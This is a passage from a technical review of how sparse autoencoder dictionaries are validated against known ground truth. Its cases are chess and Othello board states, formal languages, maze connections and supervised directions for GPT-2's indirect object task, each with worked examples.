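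A latent can also raise coverage while making the predicted board worse. A latent that fires in 450 positions, 390 of them with the knight on f3, has an F1 of 0.92 for the knight, so it would raise coverage. But its precision is only 0.87, which is too low for it to be used in predicting the board. If it replaced A and B, the predicted board would never contain the knight.

On a full board with 20 pieces, votes for 18 pieces, 17 of them correct, would give an F1 of 2 × 17 / (18 + 20) = 0.89.

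A dictionary of combinations, such as "red circle" and "green triangle", therefore gets a perfect reconstruction score but a lower coverage score, so a validation should report both.

### Scores against the probes and the random model

Karvonen and colleagues compare the best SAEs with linear probes, and with SAEs trained on a copy of the model that has random weights.

| | SAE, random model | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
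|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs capture most of the board, but individual latents match individual pieces much less well. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many latents detect configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. The chess figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's appendix gives different values, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explanation.

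The published Othello coverage of 0.52 is probably too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the evaluation code leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by 192, so even a perfect SAE could score only 128/192, or 0.667. They kept this divisor to keep their results comparable with the 2024 ones. If the 0.52 was calculated with the same divisor, the corrected value is 0.78. The probe's 0.99 exceeds 0.667, so it must come from a different calculation. The gap between the SAE and the probe would then be 0.21 instead of the published 0.47.

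The same correction raises the random model's coverage from 0.27 to about 0.41. A latent that always fires would score about the same. On average over a game, about 34 squares are occupied, half by each player, so a typical property holds in about 27% of positions, and constant firing gives an F1 of about 0.4. The baseline for reconstruction is much lower because reconstruction doesn't use latents with a precision of only 0.27.

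SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher on coverage and reconstruction than those with 4,096, although the two sizes were equal by older measures, preserving the model's predictions equally well at a given L0. Part of the advantage in coverage may come from having more latents to choose from, since the best of 8,192 will tend to beat the best of 4,096 even if the extra ones are poor.

### Confirming that the model represents the state

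A low score counts against an SAE only if the model represents the property. The probes in the table show that the model represents piece positions, but they are less conclusive for some of the strategic properties. For forks, where one piece attacks two others, the best latent had an F1 of 0.38, but the probe reached only 0.68. For pins, the best latent had 0.33 and the probe 0.67. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the model does not appear to represent these properties linearly, and may not represent them at all.

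A high score can be equally misleading. The best latent for whether the player to move still has a queen had an F1 of 0.96, but the best latent from the random model had 0.93. Queens usually stay on the board until late in the game, so the move number is nearly enough to predict the answer. In contrast, the score for whether an en passant capture is legal fell from 0.90 in the trained model to 0.06 in the random one. (En passant is a special pawn capture, available for one move only.)

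Pieces that have not yet moved cause a similar problem. An SAE on the first layer of the chess model, where probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares were included and 0.01 when they were excluded. Karvonen and colleagues therefore exclude these pieces from their results.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Results also depend on how the known state is labelled. Linear probes of the Othello model did well when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, whereas early probes trained to classify them as black or white did poorly.

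Suppose the model marks a disc on e4 with +1 if it belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Black discs then get +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If the model also stores whose turn it is as +1 or −1, the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, which no weighted sum of them can equal. A linear probe for black discs therefore fails, although the activation contains the necessary information.

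In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) measured the difference on a smaller 6 × 6 board. Linear probes were 98.0% accurate at classifying squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", but only 75.5% accurate at classifying them as "black", "white" or "empty". A probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colours would be right about 72% of the time.

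A latent that perfectly tracks the mover's discs can score poorly if the ground truth labels discs by colour. If a latent fires exactly when e4 holds one of the mover's discs, and both colours are equally common there, its precision and recall for "black disc on e4" are both 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by using only activations from just before white's move, when the mover's discs are always white.

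Some chess latents seem to use a mirrored board. One fires for knights on e2 or e7, depending on whose turn it is. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these squares, though unrelated in absolute coordinates, may both represent "opponent's knight one square from its back rank".

In Othello, counting moves does not always show whose turn it is, because a player with no legal move must pass and the move lists do not mark passes. Cao and colleagues therefore replay each game to find the player to move. They also found that the public test file is sorted and cut off at a size limit. One of the four possible opening moves starts only 10.8% of its games, rather than the 25% that symmetry requires. Differences between squares may come from this imbalance rather than from the model.

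### Other studies of Othello models

He, Ge and colleagues trained dictionaries on a smaller Othello model, with 6 layers and 128 dimensions, in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They found latents for the current move, the owner of a square, empty squares and legal moves. They report that the dictionaries contain every *type* of feature that probes had found, but not how many squares had such a latent, so coverage could still be low.

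Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, argue that SAEs give clearer insight than probes. They trained ten SAEs per layer with different random seeds and counted the squares for which latents were the best classifiers. Corners and edges dominated in the first layer, and central squares became more prominent in later layers. But the count included latents with an AUROC as low as 0.7, so it shows where the SAEs found some signal, which is a much weaker result than recovering the state of a square. AUROC is the probability that a latent's value is higher on a random positive example than on a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

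Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect stable discs, which can never change colour again. They found most of these latents in layers 2 to 4, but the results varied between seeds, and they acknowledge that the latents may detect simpler patterns such as occupied corners. Their labelling rule, as described, treats any disc on an edge as stable if it is next to a stable disc, whatever the colours. But black can flip a white disc beside a black corner by playing on its other side, so the rule would label some discs incorrectly.

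Zhang reversed the usual approach by fitting decision trees that use about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the board and the game so far to predict when each latent fires. The trees reached an F1 above 0.99 for 35.8% of the SAE latents in the first layer, but for only 6.8% in the last. Many of the simple latents tracked the history of the game, for instance by firing until someone had played on a particular square. Because Zhang balanced the numbers of firings and non-firings in the samples, the trees' precision would be lower at natural frequencies, especially for rare latents.

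Zhang trained the SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, with no separate term for reconstruction error, and they kept its accuracy on legal moves within 0.33 percentage points of the original 99.62%. Zhang infers from this that latents without a simple explanation reflect the model's own representation rather than a failure of training. I don't think this follows, because the rotated arrows in the colour and shape example preserve every activation exactly and are still the wrong dictionary.

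Zhang also tested whether the latents affect the model's output. Setting a latent for "nobody has played on square 16" to zero reduced the probability of a move there by more than 90% at all 14 steps where it was legal. Zhang then set ten latents for an opponent's disc on square 20 to zero. The total probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20.0% to 34.1%. When an unrelated latent was changed instead, it rose only to 20.4%. The effects are clear, but all the experiments used a single game.

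Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE at the layer that Karvonen and colleagues had used. They chose SAEs with 8,192 latents and similar L0 values, between 184 and 260. Despite their similar sparsity, the SAEs had reconstruction scores ranging from 0.464 to 0.938. The comparison does not isolate the effect of SAE type, however, because five of the SAEs came from the 2024 study and used activations that were scaled differently from those used for the other three.

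The same paper used the SAEs to detect illegal moves from the distance between the activations at consecutive moves. This gave an AUROC of 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of a Gated SAE, compared with 0.94 for a supervised probe. The latents were somewhat useful in practice, but this is only indirect evidence that they match the true features.

### Formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three such languages: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions, and simple English sentences. More than 99% of the strings each model generated were valid.

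In the arithmetic language, operators come before their operands, and the hidden state is a counter of the expressions still needed, which starts at 1. A digit lowers the counter by 1. An operator with two operands raises it by 1, because it takes the place of one needed expression and requires two more. For example, the sequence "plus, times, 3" moves the counter from 1 to 2, then to 3, then back to 2.

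TopK SAEs had a latent that fired exactly when the counter was 1. In the bracket language, one latent fired when the number of open brackets exceeded a threshold, and in the English one, there were latents for each part of speech. SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently failed to produce interpretable latents.

The results depended heavily on the training settings. Menon and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured what percentage of generated strings were still valid. For TopK SAEs on arithmetic, the average was 99.9% with no normalisation and 0% when both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalised. On brackets, the best of the four settings averaged only about 50%, so an SAE trained on brackets may have a latent that tracks bracket depth and still not describe the model faithfully.

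The latents also failed the causal tests. Menon and colleagues set the counter latent to zero, to its largest observed value, and to the negative of that value. If the model used this latent to decide when to stop, a high value should have made it generate one more expression and stop. Instead, the model always generated the correct number of expressions (1, 2, 4 or 8). Changing the latent for adjectives also had essentially no effect on the generated English.

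Menon and colleagues conclude that these latents are only correlated with the state, and they propose an additional loss term that rewards causal effects. The null result has other possible explanations. The model might use a graded counter spread over several latents, in which case changing the latent for "exactly one" would leave most of the counter intact. Later layers might also restore the information. Zhang, using dictionaries trained on a different part of the network, found that removing latents for one square changed the predictions at layer 4 but not at layers 2 and 3. A useful control would be to change the activation along a probe's direction for the counter. If that altered the number of expressions while changing the latent did not, the SAE would be at fault.

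### Mazes

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, obtained more positive causal results. Their transformers read a maze as a semicolon-separated list of connections between neighbouring cells, then generate the path from a start to a target. The hidden state is the set of connections in the maze.

Spies and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations after the first layer and fitted decision trees to predict each connection from the latents at the semicolon that follows it. In a model called Terry, a single latent represented each connection almost perfectly. In another, called Stan, the trees needed two latents, one specific to that connection and one active for all connections. Stan uses learned vectors for token positions, and Spies and colleagues speculate that it uses two latents because it does not fully separate position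 from the maze. A coverage score tests one latent at a time, so it might underrate such a code.

This study also provides a check on directions. Certain attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two cells to the semicolon, and the model's weights determine the vectors these heads write. In Stan, these vectors agreed closely with the decoder directions once Spies and colleagues had allowed for the two-part code. The vectors are only a partial reference for directions, because later processing in the same layer may alter them.

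To test for causal effects, Spies and colleagues switched connection latents on or off and checked whether the model's path changed accordingly. Switching a latent on was generally more effective than switching it off. In Stan, adding a connection this way worked in 35% of cases, even though the researchers changed only the connection-specific latent. Removing connections never worked in Stan, but this is weak evidence about its latents because the test mazes had one more connection than those in training, and Stan could not solve mazes of that length even without an intervention.

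### Whose catalogue?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on properties chosen by researchers. A model might represent a row of three discs as one unit. An SAE that found this unit would score lower on coverage because the catalogue lists the three squares separately. The probes' high accuracy does not rule this out, since a probe can detect "my disc on e4" by combining several larger patterns.

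Expanding the catalogue helps only to a degree. Zhang's 700 descriptions still left about 20% of SAE latents without an adequate explanation, even with 100 trees instead of one. Some of the unexplained latents may represent real patterns that nobody thought to list, while others may be arbitrary mixtures. (Zhang states that a single tree explains about 70% of latents with an F1 above 0.9, but the thesis's results by layer add up to only about half.)

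The objection matters less when comparing SAEs trained on the same activations, since they are all scored against the same catalogue. Even then, the catalogue could favour an SAE that happens to divide the board as people do. The evidence that an SAE has missed a property is strongest when a probe finds the property, intervening along the probe's direction changes the model's moves as the rules predict, and no small group of latents detects the property.

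### Dense features

Game features are also much denser than language features are thought to be. On average, about 34 of the 128 Othello piece properties hold at once, while SynthSAEBench has about 34 active features out of 16,384. Spies and colleagues make a similar point about mazes, where many connections exist at once and all are about equally likely.

SAEs are probably more likely to learn latents for combinations of features when the features are active often. In the colour and shape example, the L1 penalty favoured latents for pairs when nearly every input had both a colour and a shape, and latents for the true features when enough inputs had only one. Neighbouring squares on a board are often occupied together, so low coverage in games may exaggerate how often SAEs combine features in language. The rare en passant property, which had a coverage of 0.90 against 0.96 for the probe,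 fits this explanation, although one property is weak evidence.

In other respects, games are too easy a test. The 128 piece properties could all have perpendicular directions in a 512-dimensional space, so representing the board does not require superposition. Most of these properties also occur in every game, so an SAE gets far more examples of them than it would of a rare topic in text. Reporting coverage separately for common and rare properties would show how much an SAE's score depends on how often the properties occur.

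## Building a reference dictionary from labelled prompts

Researchers can estimate the true directions for some narrow tasks in ordinary language, though knowing the rules of a game is not enough to identify them. Makelov and colleagues estimate the directions by averaging the activations of labelled prompts, and use the resulting supervised dictionary as a standard for judging SAEs.

### The task and its attributes

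The main example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe such a prompt: the recipient (Mary), the giver (John), and the name order (whether the recipient or the giver comes first in the opening clause). On the test prompts, the recipient was the model's top prediction about 91% of the time, and was more likely than the giver about 99% of the time.

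The attributes came from earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2022), who had traced the model's computation to 26 attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. Some of these heads detect the repeated name. Others pass its identity and position on to the last token, where "name mover" heads use this information to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues studied the 64-dimensional vectors inside these heads: the queries and keys that determine which tokens a head copies from, the values it copies, and its output.

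### Averaging prompts into directions

The method assumes that each activation is approximately the overall mean plus one direction for each attribute:

a ≈ E[a] + u(recipient) + u(giver) + u(order).

The direction for a value is the mean activation of the prompts with that value, minus the overall mean. For example,

u(recipient = Mary) = E[a | recipient = Mary] − E[a].

Suppose activations have two dimensions and, leaving the giver aside, there are four equally common kinds of prompt.

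| Recipient | Recipient's place | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | first | (5, 3) |
| Mary | second | (5, 1) |
| Anna | first | (1, 3) |
| Anna | second | (1, 1) |

The overall mean is (3, 2). Mary's prompts average (5, 2), so her direction is (2, 0), and Anna's is (−2, 0). The directions for "first" and "second" are (0, 1) and (0, −1). For Mary in first place, the mean plus the two directions is (3, 2) + (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (5, 3), which matches the activation exactly. Subtracting Mary's direction and adding Anna's gives (1, 3), the correct activation for Anna in first place.

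With 216 names, the full dictionary has 434 directions, and each activation uses three of them. A direction has the same strength whenever it is used, unlike an SAE latent, whose strength varies. Makelov and colleagues consider this reasonable here because a name is either present or not.

The averages also show whether the activations represent an attribute. With unlimited data, all the directions for an attribute are zero if and only if a linear probe for it could do no better than a constant guess. With limited data they are never exactly zero, so a sensible check is to compare their lengths with those of directions computed from shuffled labels.

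### When averaging gives the wrong directions

Averaging works only if the attributes are statistically independent. Suppose Mary comes first in 75% of her prompts and Anna in 25% of hers. The overall mean is still (3, 2), but Mary's prompts average (5, 2.5), so her direction becomes (2, 0.5). The direction for "first" becomes (1, 1), and each direction now contains part of the other. The reconstruction for Mary in first place is then (6, 3.5) instead of (5, 3), because it counts the shared parts twice. Replacing Mary with Anna in that prompt also fails, giving (1, 2), which is halfway between Anna in first place and Anna in second.

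Least-squares regression avoids this by choosing all the directions together, so as to minimise the average of

‖a − E[a] − u(recipient) − u(giver) − u(order)‖².

In the example, it recovers the original directions, which reconstruct every activation perfectly. Makelov and colleagues recommend it whenever attributes are dependent. But it fails if the dependence is total. If Mary always came first and Anna always second, no method could separate the names from their order.

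Even the attributes in this task are slightly dependent, because the two names in a prompt always differ. With n equally common names, the averaged direction for Mary as recipient contains −1/(n − 1) times the direction for Mary as giver. Its magnitude is about half a percent with 216 names, which is negligible, but would be 11% with ten.

### Testing the reconstructions

Makelov and colleagues test each dictionary in three ways, the first of which evaluates its reconstructions as a whole. They measure the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the recipient minus that of the giver. It averages about 3.3 on their prompts. To test sufficiency, they replace the activations in a group of heads with the dictionary's reconstructions. If the logit difference is then 3.0, the score is 3.0 / 3.3 = 0.91.

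To test necessity, they remove the reconstruction â and keep only the mean activation plus the reconstruction error, a − â. If the dictionary captures everything relevant to the task, this should harm performance as much as keeping only the mean. Suppose the logit difference is 1.3 with the mean alone and 1.8 with the error added. The error must then contain some useful information, and the score is

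1 − |1.8 − 1.3| / |3.3 − 1.3| = 0.75.

In this example, the mean alone would have a sufficiency score of 1.3 / 3.3 = 0.39, even though the mean is the same for every prompt. A sufficiency score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for the mean.

The supervised dictionary did well on both measures. L1 SAEs trained on the task's prompts ("task SAEs") did moderately worse, and L1 SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. Between 20 and 90% of the general-text SAEs' latents were also dead, depending on the location.

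Like the board reconstruction score, this test would not expose a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of recipient, giver and order.

### Testing control

The second test checks whether using a dictionary to change one attribute leaves the others undisturbed. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the researchers first run the model on a counterfactual prompt, which is identical except for that name, and record the activations. Substituting these into the original run shows what a perfect edit would do. The researchers then make the same change using the dictionary and report how often the two edits lead to the same next token.

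With the supervised dictionary, the edit subtracts one direction and adds another. With an SAE, the edit may remove latents that are active on the original prompt and add latents that are active on the counterfactual prompt, up to a total of k. The researchers look for the choice that brings the activation closest to the counterfactual one, but finding the best choice is NP-hard, so they use a greedy search. Because the search can pick different latents for each prompt, an SAE can pass even if it has no single latent for "Mary".

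A dictionary with one latent per combination could still cheat, since exchanging that one latent would replace the whole activation. To detect this, the researchers measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If latent i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and b is the constant offset, its weight is

fᵢdᵢ · (â − b) / ‖â − b‖².

The weights of all active latents add up to 1. In the small example, Mary in first place differs from the mean by (2, 1), so Mary's direction has a weight of 0.8 and "first" has a weight of 0.2. Editing the order should therefore remove about 20% of the reconstruction. If one latent represented "Mary in first place", the same edit would remove all of it.

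In the 2024 preprint, the supervised edits agreed with the true substitution more than 80% of the time. This test was not very informative for the giver, because the predictions mostly agreed even without an edit. In the later conference version, Makelov and colleagues also used linear probes and found that the edits changed the intended attribute and left the others intact.

Edits with the L1 task SAEs could change the name order and, to a small extent, the recipient. These edits had to exchange more latents than edits with the supervised dictionary, and the most successful ones removed more weight. Edits with the general-text SAEs often required exchanging 32 or more latents, and sometimes removed nearly the entire reconstruction.

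As a baseline, the researchers trained task SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random initial values. These did much worse than ordinary task SAEs, so the learned directions clearly contribute to control. The frozen SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on general text, but this comparison is somewhat unfair to the latter because the frozen SAEs' encoders were trained on the task's own prompts. A frozen SAE trained on general text would test more directly whether the directions learned from that text are better than random ones.

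### Testing interpretations

The third test assigns each latent the candidate description with the highest F1 score. The candidates include each name in each role, the name order, combinations such as "Mary is the recipient and comes first", the gender usually associated with a name, and unions of up to ten names, or up to 30 for general-text SAEs. Most of the analyses require an F1 of at least 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67.

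A strict threshold is particularly important for name order. Each order occurs in half the prompts, so a latent that fires on every prompt has an F1 of 0.67. The unions are also a problem because the researchers choose the names after seeing when the latent fires. A latent that fires for ten arbitrary names would have a perfect description, but this would show only that the latent depends on names.

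Many latents passed the threshold in both the task SAEs and the general-text SAEs, and their descriptions matched the known roles of the heads. For instance, the name movers' outputs contained latents for the recipient, and their queries contained latents for name order. One latent in a name mover responded to 23 names, including Elijah, Emily and Ethan, with an F1 of 0.86. A similar latent for names starting with "E" also fired on ordinary web text, just before words starting with that letter.

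In the task SAEs, keeping only latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those latents destroyed much of it. Edits to latents chosen by F1 score worked almost as well as edits found by the greedy search.

The results for the name movers' outputs depended on the F1 threshold used to select latents. When the researchers took the latents with an F1 above 0.6 from a counterfactual prompt and left the others unchanged, the model usually predicted the counterfactual name. With a threshold of 0.8, it did so much less often. Yet keeping only the latents above 0.8 from the original prompt, and taking the others from the counterfactual, preserved the original prediction. Although both interventions at 0.8 combine the best-described latents from one prompt with the rest from the other, their results probably differ because the rest of the network still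 processes the original prompt, which makes the original name easier to preserve than to replace.

### Why the later version is more favourable to SAEs

The preprint concluded that SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary. The version published at ICLR 2025 reports that Gated and TopK task SAEs are competitive with this dictionary, even when an edit is limited to exchanging two latents. The results differ because the SAEs changed, as the three researchers explain in a follow-up post, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (2024). The test was almost the same.

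*Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) follows up on a preprint whose evaluation it describes as mostly exploratory. The preprint used L1 SAEs that were trained in a simple way and chosen somewhat ad hoc, using general measures such as L0. The follow-up improved the training schedule and added Gated SAEs. It also had 56 candidates for each location, from four penalty weights and 14 training checkpoints, and selected the one whose edits came closest to the counterfactual activations. Exchanging two latents then worked almost as well as a supervised edit. Makelov credits much of the improvement to this selection method, which takes little compute.

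Selecting SAEs by a measure so close to the final test gives them an advantage they would not have without labelled prompts. The TopK results are more convincing in this respect. The researchers used only the final checkpoint and fixed the number of active latents at three, and the TopK SAEs still outperformed the Gated ones in most cases. But the researchers chose three because they knew that three attributes mattered, so some supervision remained.

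The improvement was also limited to SAEs trained on the task. The conference version still reports that L1 SAEs trained on general text do worse than L1 task SAEs. It also describes an experiment with TopK SAEs on a small model, both trained on the same general collection of children's stories. The prompts mention an animal and a sport that a child loves and end with "really loved both". Substituting activations from a prompt with a different animal made the model favour the new animal over the other animals 77% of the time. A supervised edit achieved 73%, but exchanging up to eight SAE latents did not produce the full effect. Since these SAEs had 32 or 64 active latents, eight may have been too few.

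L1 SAEs did better on another task, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" with a later year. Exchanging two latents of task SAEs matched the true substitution 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit.

The two versions are therefore compatible. SAEs can control these attributes about as well as a supervised dictionary if they are of a suitable type, have the right L0, and are trained on prompts in which little else varies. But researchers usually want to use SAEs trained on general text, and the discouraging result still holds for those.

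### Occlusion

The queries of one name mover head represent both the recipient and the giver, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the task SAEs had many latents for recipients and few for givers. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion, because one attribute seems to hide another.

To rule out poor settings, they trained SAEs on 100,000 prompts, with 1,024 to 8,192 latents and penalty weights spanning two orders of magnitude. With the best penalty weight, 81 to 85% of recipients had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5. For givers, the figure never exceeded about 10%, or 22 names.

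One possible cause is that the supervised directions for recipients were slightly longer. Under an L1 penalty, a small difference in length can have a large effect on the loss. If a feature has length ℓ and is perpendicular to the others, a dedicated latent lowers the loss by (ℓ − λ/2)² each time the feature occurs. With λ = 4, the reduction is 1 for a length of 3 but only 0.25 for a length of 2.5.

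Makelov and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting a growing fraction of the recipient's direction from each activation. As the fraction grew, the SAEs found fewer recipients and more givers, which is good evidence that magnitude plays a causal role. They could not have run this experiment without the supervised dictionary.

Magnitude may not be the whole explanation. The researchers built synthetic activations from pairs of random directions with the same average lengths as the real ones. SAEs again found the longer features more easily, but only when the researchers required a high F1, such as 0.9. At lower thresholds the difference disappeared, whereas in GPT-2 it was large even at 0.5.

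### Over-splitting

The same SAEs divided name order, which has only two values, among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same order. These sets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. If ten latents each cover a tenth of the prompts with a given order, each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18. An interpretability test would miss them, although together they identify the order perfectly.

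SAEs trained with different random seeds or on different prompts split name order in similar ways more often than chance, so overfitting to a particular training run can't fully explain the splitting.

The training objective can favour splitting one feature across many latents. Makelov and colleagues showed this with a toy model in 100 dimensions. They drew points from two equally common clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, whose centres lay in opposite directions at a distance of 2 from the origin. The ideal dictionary has two latents, one for each cluster. But a dictionary of 1,000 latents pointing towards randomly drawn points had a lower loss at every penalty weight they compared, even with unlimited data.

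This may be because the centres contribute only 4 to the average squared length of a point, while the variation around them contributes 100. Two latents for the centres can therefore remove only a small part of the error, and additional latents can fit some of the remaining variation. In GPT-2, variation due to the names might have the same effect on latents for name order. Makelov and colleagues add that splitting isn't necessarily a failure, because a two-valued attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations.

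### Choosing locations automatically with SAGE

Makelov and colleagues needed a detailed account of how GPT-2 performs the task in order to know which heads to examine, and they trained SAEs for each location. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice of locations and avoids training an SAE for each one.

To find the locations for an attribute, they take pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute. For every connection between two attention heads, they estimate how much the logit difference would change if the connection carried the activation from the other prompt. Measuring this directly would require separate runs for each connection, so they multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the logit difference, averaged over the two prompts. If an activation differs by 2 and the average gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is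 0.6. Running the model forwards and backwards once on each prompt gives the estimates for all connections.

They average these estimates over 250 pairs and keep the highest-scoring connections, 300 in the small models and 1,600 in Gemma-2-2B. The estimates are approximate, so they then check groups of connections by replacing the activations with their means, and discard the groups that have little effect. At the remaining locations, they compute supervised directions by least squares and fit a separate strength for each direction on each activation, since not every attribute is binary.

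The researchers avoid a great deal of training by not training SAEs for individual heads and instead using existing SAEs for the residual stream, which is the running sum of the outputs of all earlier components. If a head adds an important direction to this sum, a good SAE should have latents for it. They take the latents that are active on the residual stream, keep those that align best with the head's output, and fit their strengths by least squares. Because these fitted strengths replace those from the SAE's encoder, the results mostly reflect the latents' directions and are weaker evidence of whether the latents fire with the right strength.

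On the indirect object task, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. Two public SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did much worse. Even 16 exchanges rarely succeeded in changing the giver or the name order. These SAE results, from SAEs that other people had trained, agree with what Makelov and colleagues found for general-text SAEs.

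Venhoff and colleagues then tested Gemma-2-2B on an induction task, in which the model must continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The supervised dictionary again did well, scoring above 0.9, and more than 80% of its edits succeeded. At the locations where edits mattered most, 16 exchanges of SAE latents succeeded in 40 to 50% of cases, while no cases succeeded without an edit. With only two exchanges, the success rate was 25% for an SAE with about 65,000 latents and roughly 5% for one with about 16,000.

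SAGE extends the method to a larger model and to tasks that nobody has analysed in detail. But the prompts still follow rigid templates, with only ten names for the indirect object task, and a researcher still has to choose the attributes.

### Whether the attributes are the model's own

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that human-chosen attributes may be an unfair standard for judging an SAE. Their tests offer some protection, because a poor choice of attributes can fail the tests. For example, when they described each prompt by its first, second and third names instead, the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly.

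They also tried a more flexible dictionary that gave each name separate directions for first and second place, in case the model represented "Mary in first place" as a single unit. The simpler dictionary, with separate directions for names and order, gave largely the same reconstructions, explaining 91 to 100% of the variance in the flexible dictionary's reconstructions, averaged over groups of heads. This is evidence that these heads represent order largely separately from the names, at least in these prompts.

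Earlier evidence also supports name order as an attribute. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the main signal the name movers use to avoid a name depends on whether that name came first or second. But *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the signal depends instead on whether the repeated name comes after the word "and". The experiment replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with those from almost entirely different prompts, preserving only whether the name came before or after "and". This recovered 93% of the average logit difference, relative to zeroing the outputs.

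In the prompts of Makelov and colleagues, the two names always appear on either side of "and", so the prompts' labels can't distinguish the two explanations. The supervised direction would be the same under either label and would pass the same tests. Telling the explanations apart would require other sentences, such as ones that introduce the names without "and". Good results on one set of templates are therefore stronger evidence for the direction than for its label.

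Other dictionaries could fit the activations equally well. Suppose the model represents "Mary" as a gender direction of length 3 plus a perpendicular correction of length 1 for the individual name. The supervised direction for Mary would be their sum, which has a cosine of only 1/√10, or 0.32, with the correction. An SAE that found both parts perfectly would look poor if the researcher compared its directions with the supervised ones. But changing the name with that SAE would require exchanging only the correction, or both parts if the new name had a different gender.

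In the follow-up post, the SAE latents had fairly high cosine similarity with the supervised directions for recipients but lower similarity for name order, probably because of splitting. Gated SAEs were better at editing than L1 SAEs, yet their latents were somewhat less similar to the supervised directions. A supervised dictionary is therefore a more reliable standard for what an SAE should be able to do than for which directions it should contain.

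Even the control test assumes that a good dictionary can control the chosen attributes with few latents. Makelov and colleagues describe a dictionary in which each latent stands for a pair of names and each name belongs to two pairs. Changing one name would then require exchanging four latents, so this dictionary would do badly with k = 2 even if the model used such pairs. They suspect that their L1 SAEs learned something similar, with latents for small, overlapping groups of names. This could explain an SAE that fails at k = 2 but succeeds at a slightly higher k, provided that the edits still remove little weight. It does not explain the general-text SAEs that needed 32 or more latents and discarded most of the reconstruction.

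## Testing whether position and content are separated

A supervised dictionary depends on attributes that people choose, and the labels for those attributes can be ambiguous, as with name order in the indirect object task. A token's position in the text is less ambiguous because researchers can find it by counting, without human labels. They can also change an item's position without changing the item. Position and content are therefore convenient for testing whether a dictionary represents two variables separately or, like the one with a latent for "red circle", has latents for their combinations.

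### Absolute position, relative order and pointers

Absolute position is a token's index in the whole input, such as 57th. Relative order is an item's place with respect to other items, such as which of two names comes first or how far a word is from the start of its sentence. A pointer is a variable that specifies which place to read from. For example, when a model has to answer a multiple-choice question with the letter of the correct choice, its activation at the last token before the reply might contain a pointer to the third choice. That token's own position has nothing to do with which choice is correct, so a latent for the pointer is not a latent for absolute position.

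Small changes to the prompt can distinguish the three. Adding a sentence before the question changes the absolute position of every later token, but not the order of the choices or the pointer. Swapping the correct choice with another changes the pointer but leaves the last token in place if the two choices have the same number of tokens.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the researcher records activations for every item at every position. Each activation then splits into four parts:

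h(item, position) = mean + position effect + content effect + interaction.

Like a supervised direction, each position effect or content effect is an average activation minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. This is a two-way analysis of variance. Averaging works because crossing position with content makes them independent.

Take two items, A and B, at two positions, with activations in two dimensions.

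| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Item B | (1, 1) | (1, 5) | (1, 3) |
| Average | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 2.5) |

The position effects are (0, −1.5) and (0, 1.5), and the content effects are (1, −0.5) for A and (−1, 0.5) for B. For B at position 2, the mean and the two effects add up to

(2, 2.5) + (0, 1.5) + (−1, 0.5) = (1, 4.5).

The true activation is (1, 5), so an interaction of (0, 0.5) remains. The interaction is also (0, 0.5) for A at position 1, and it is (0, −0.5) for the other two cells. It arises because moving from position 1 to position 2 adds 2 to the second coordinate for A but 4 for B. If B's activation at position 2 had been (1, 3), there would be no interaction.

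The average squared length is 2.25 for the position effects, 1.25 for the content effects and 0.25 for the interactions. These sum to the total variance of 3.75, so position accounts for 60% of it, content for 33% and the interaction for 7%.

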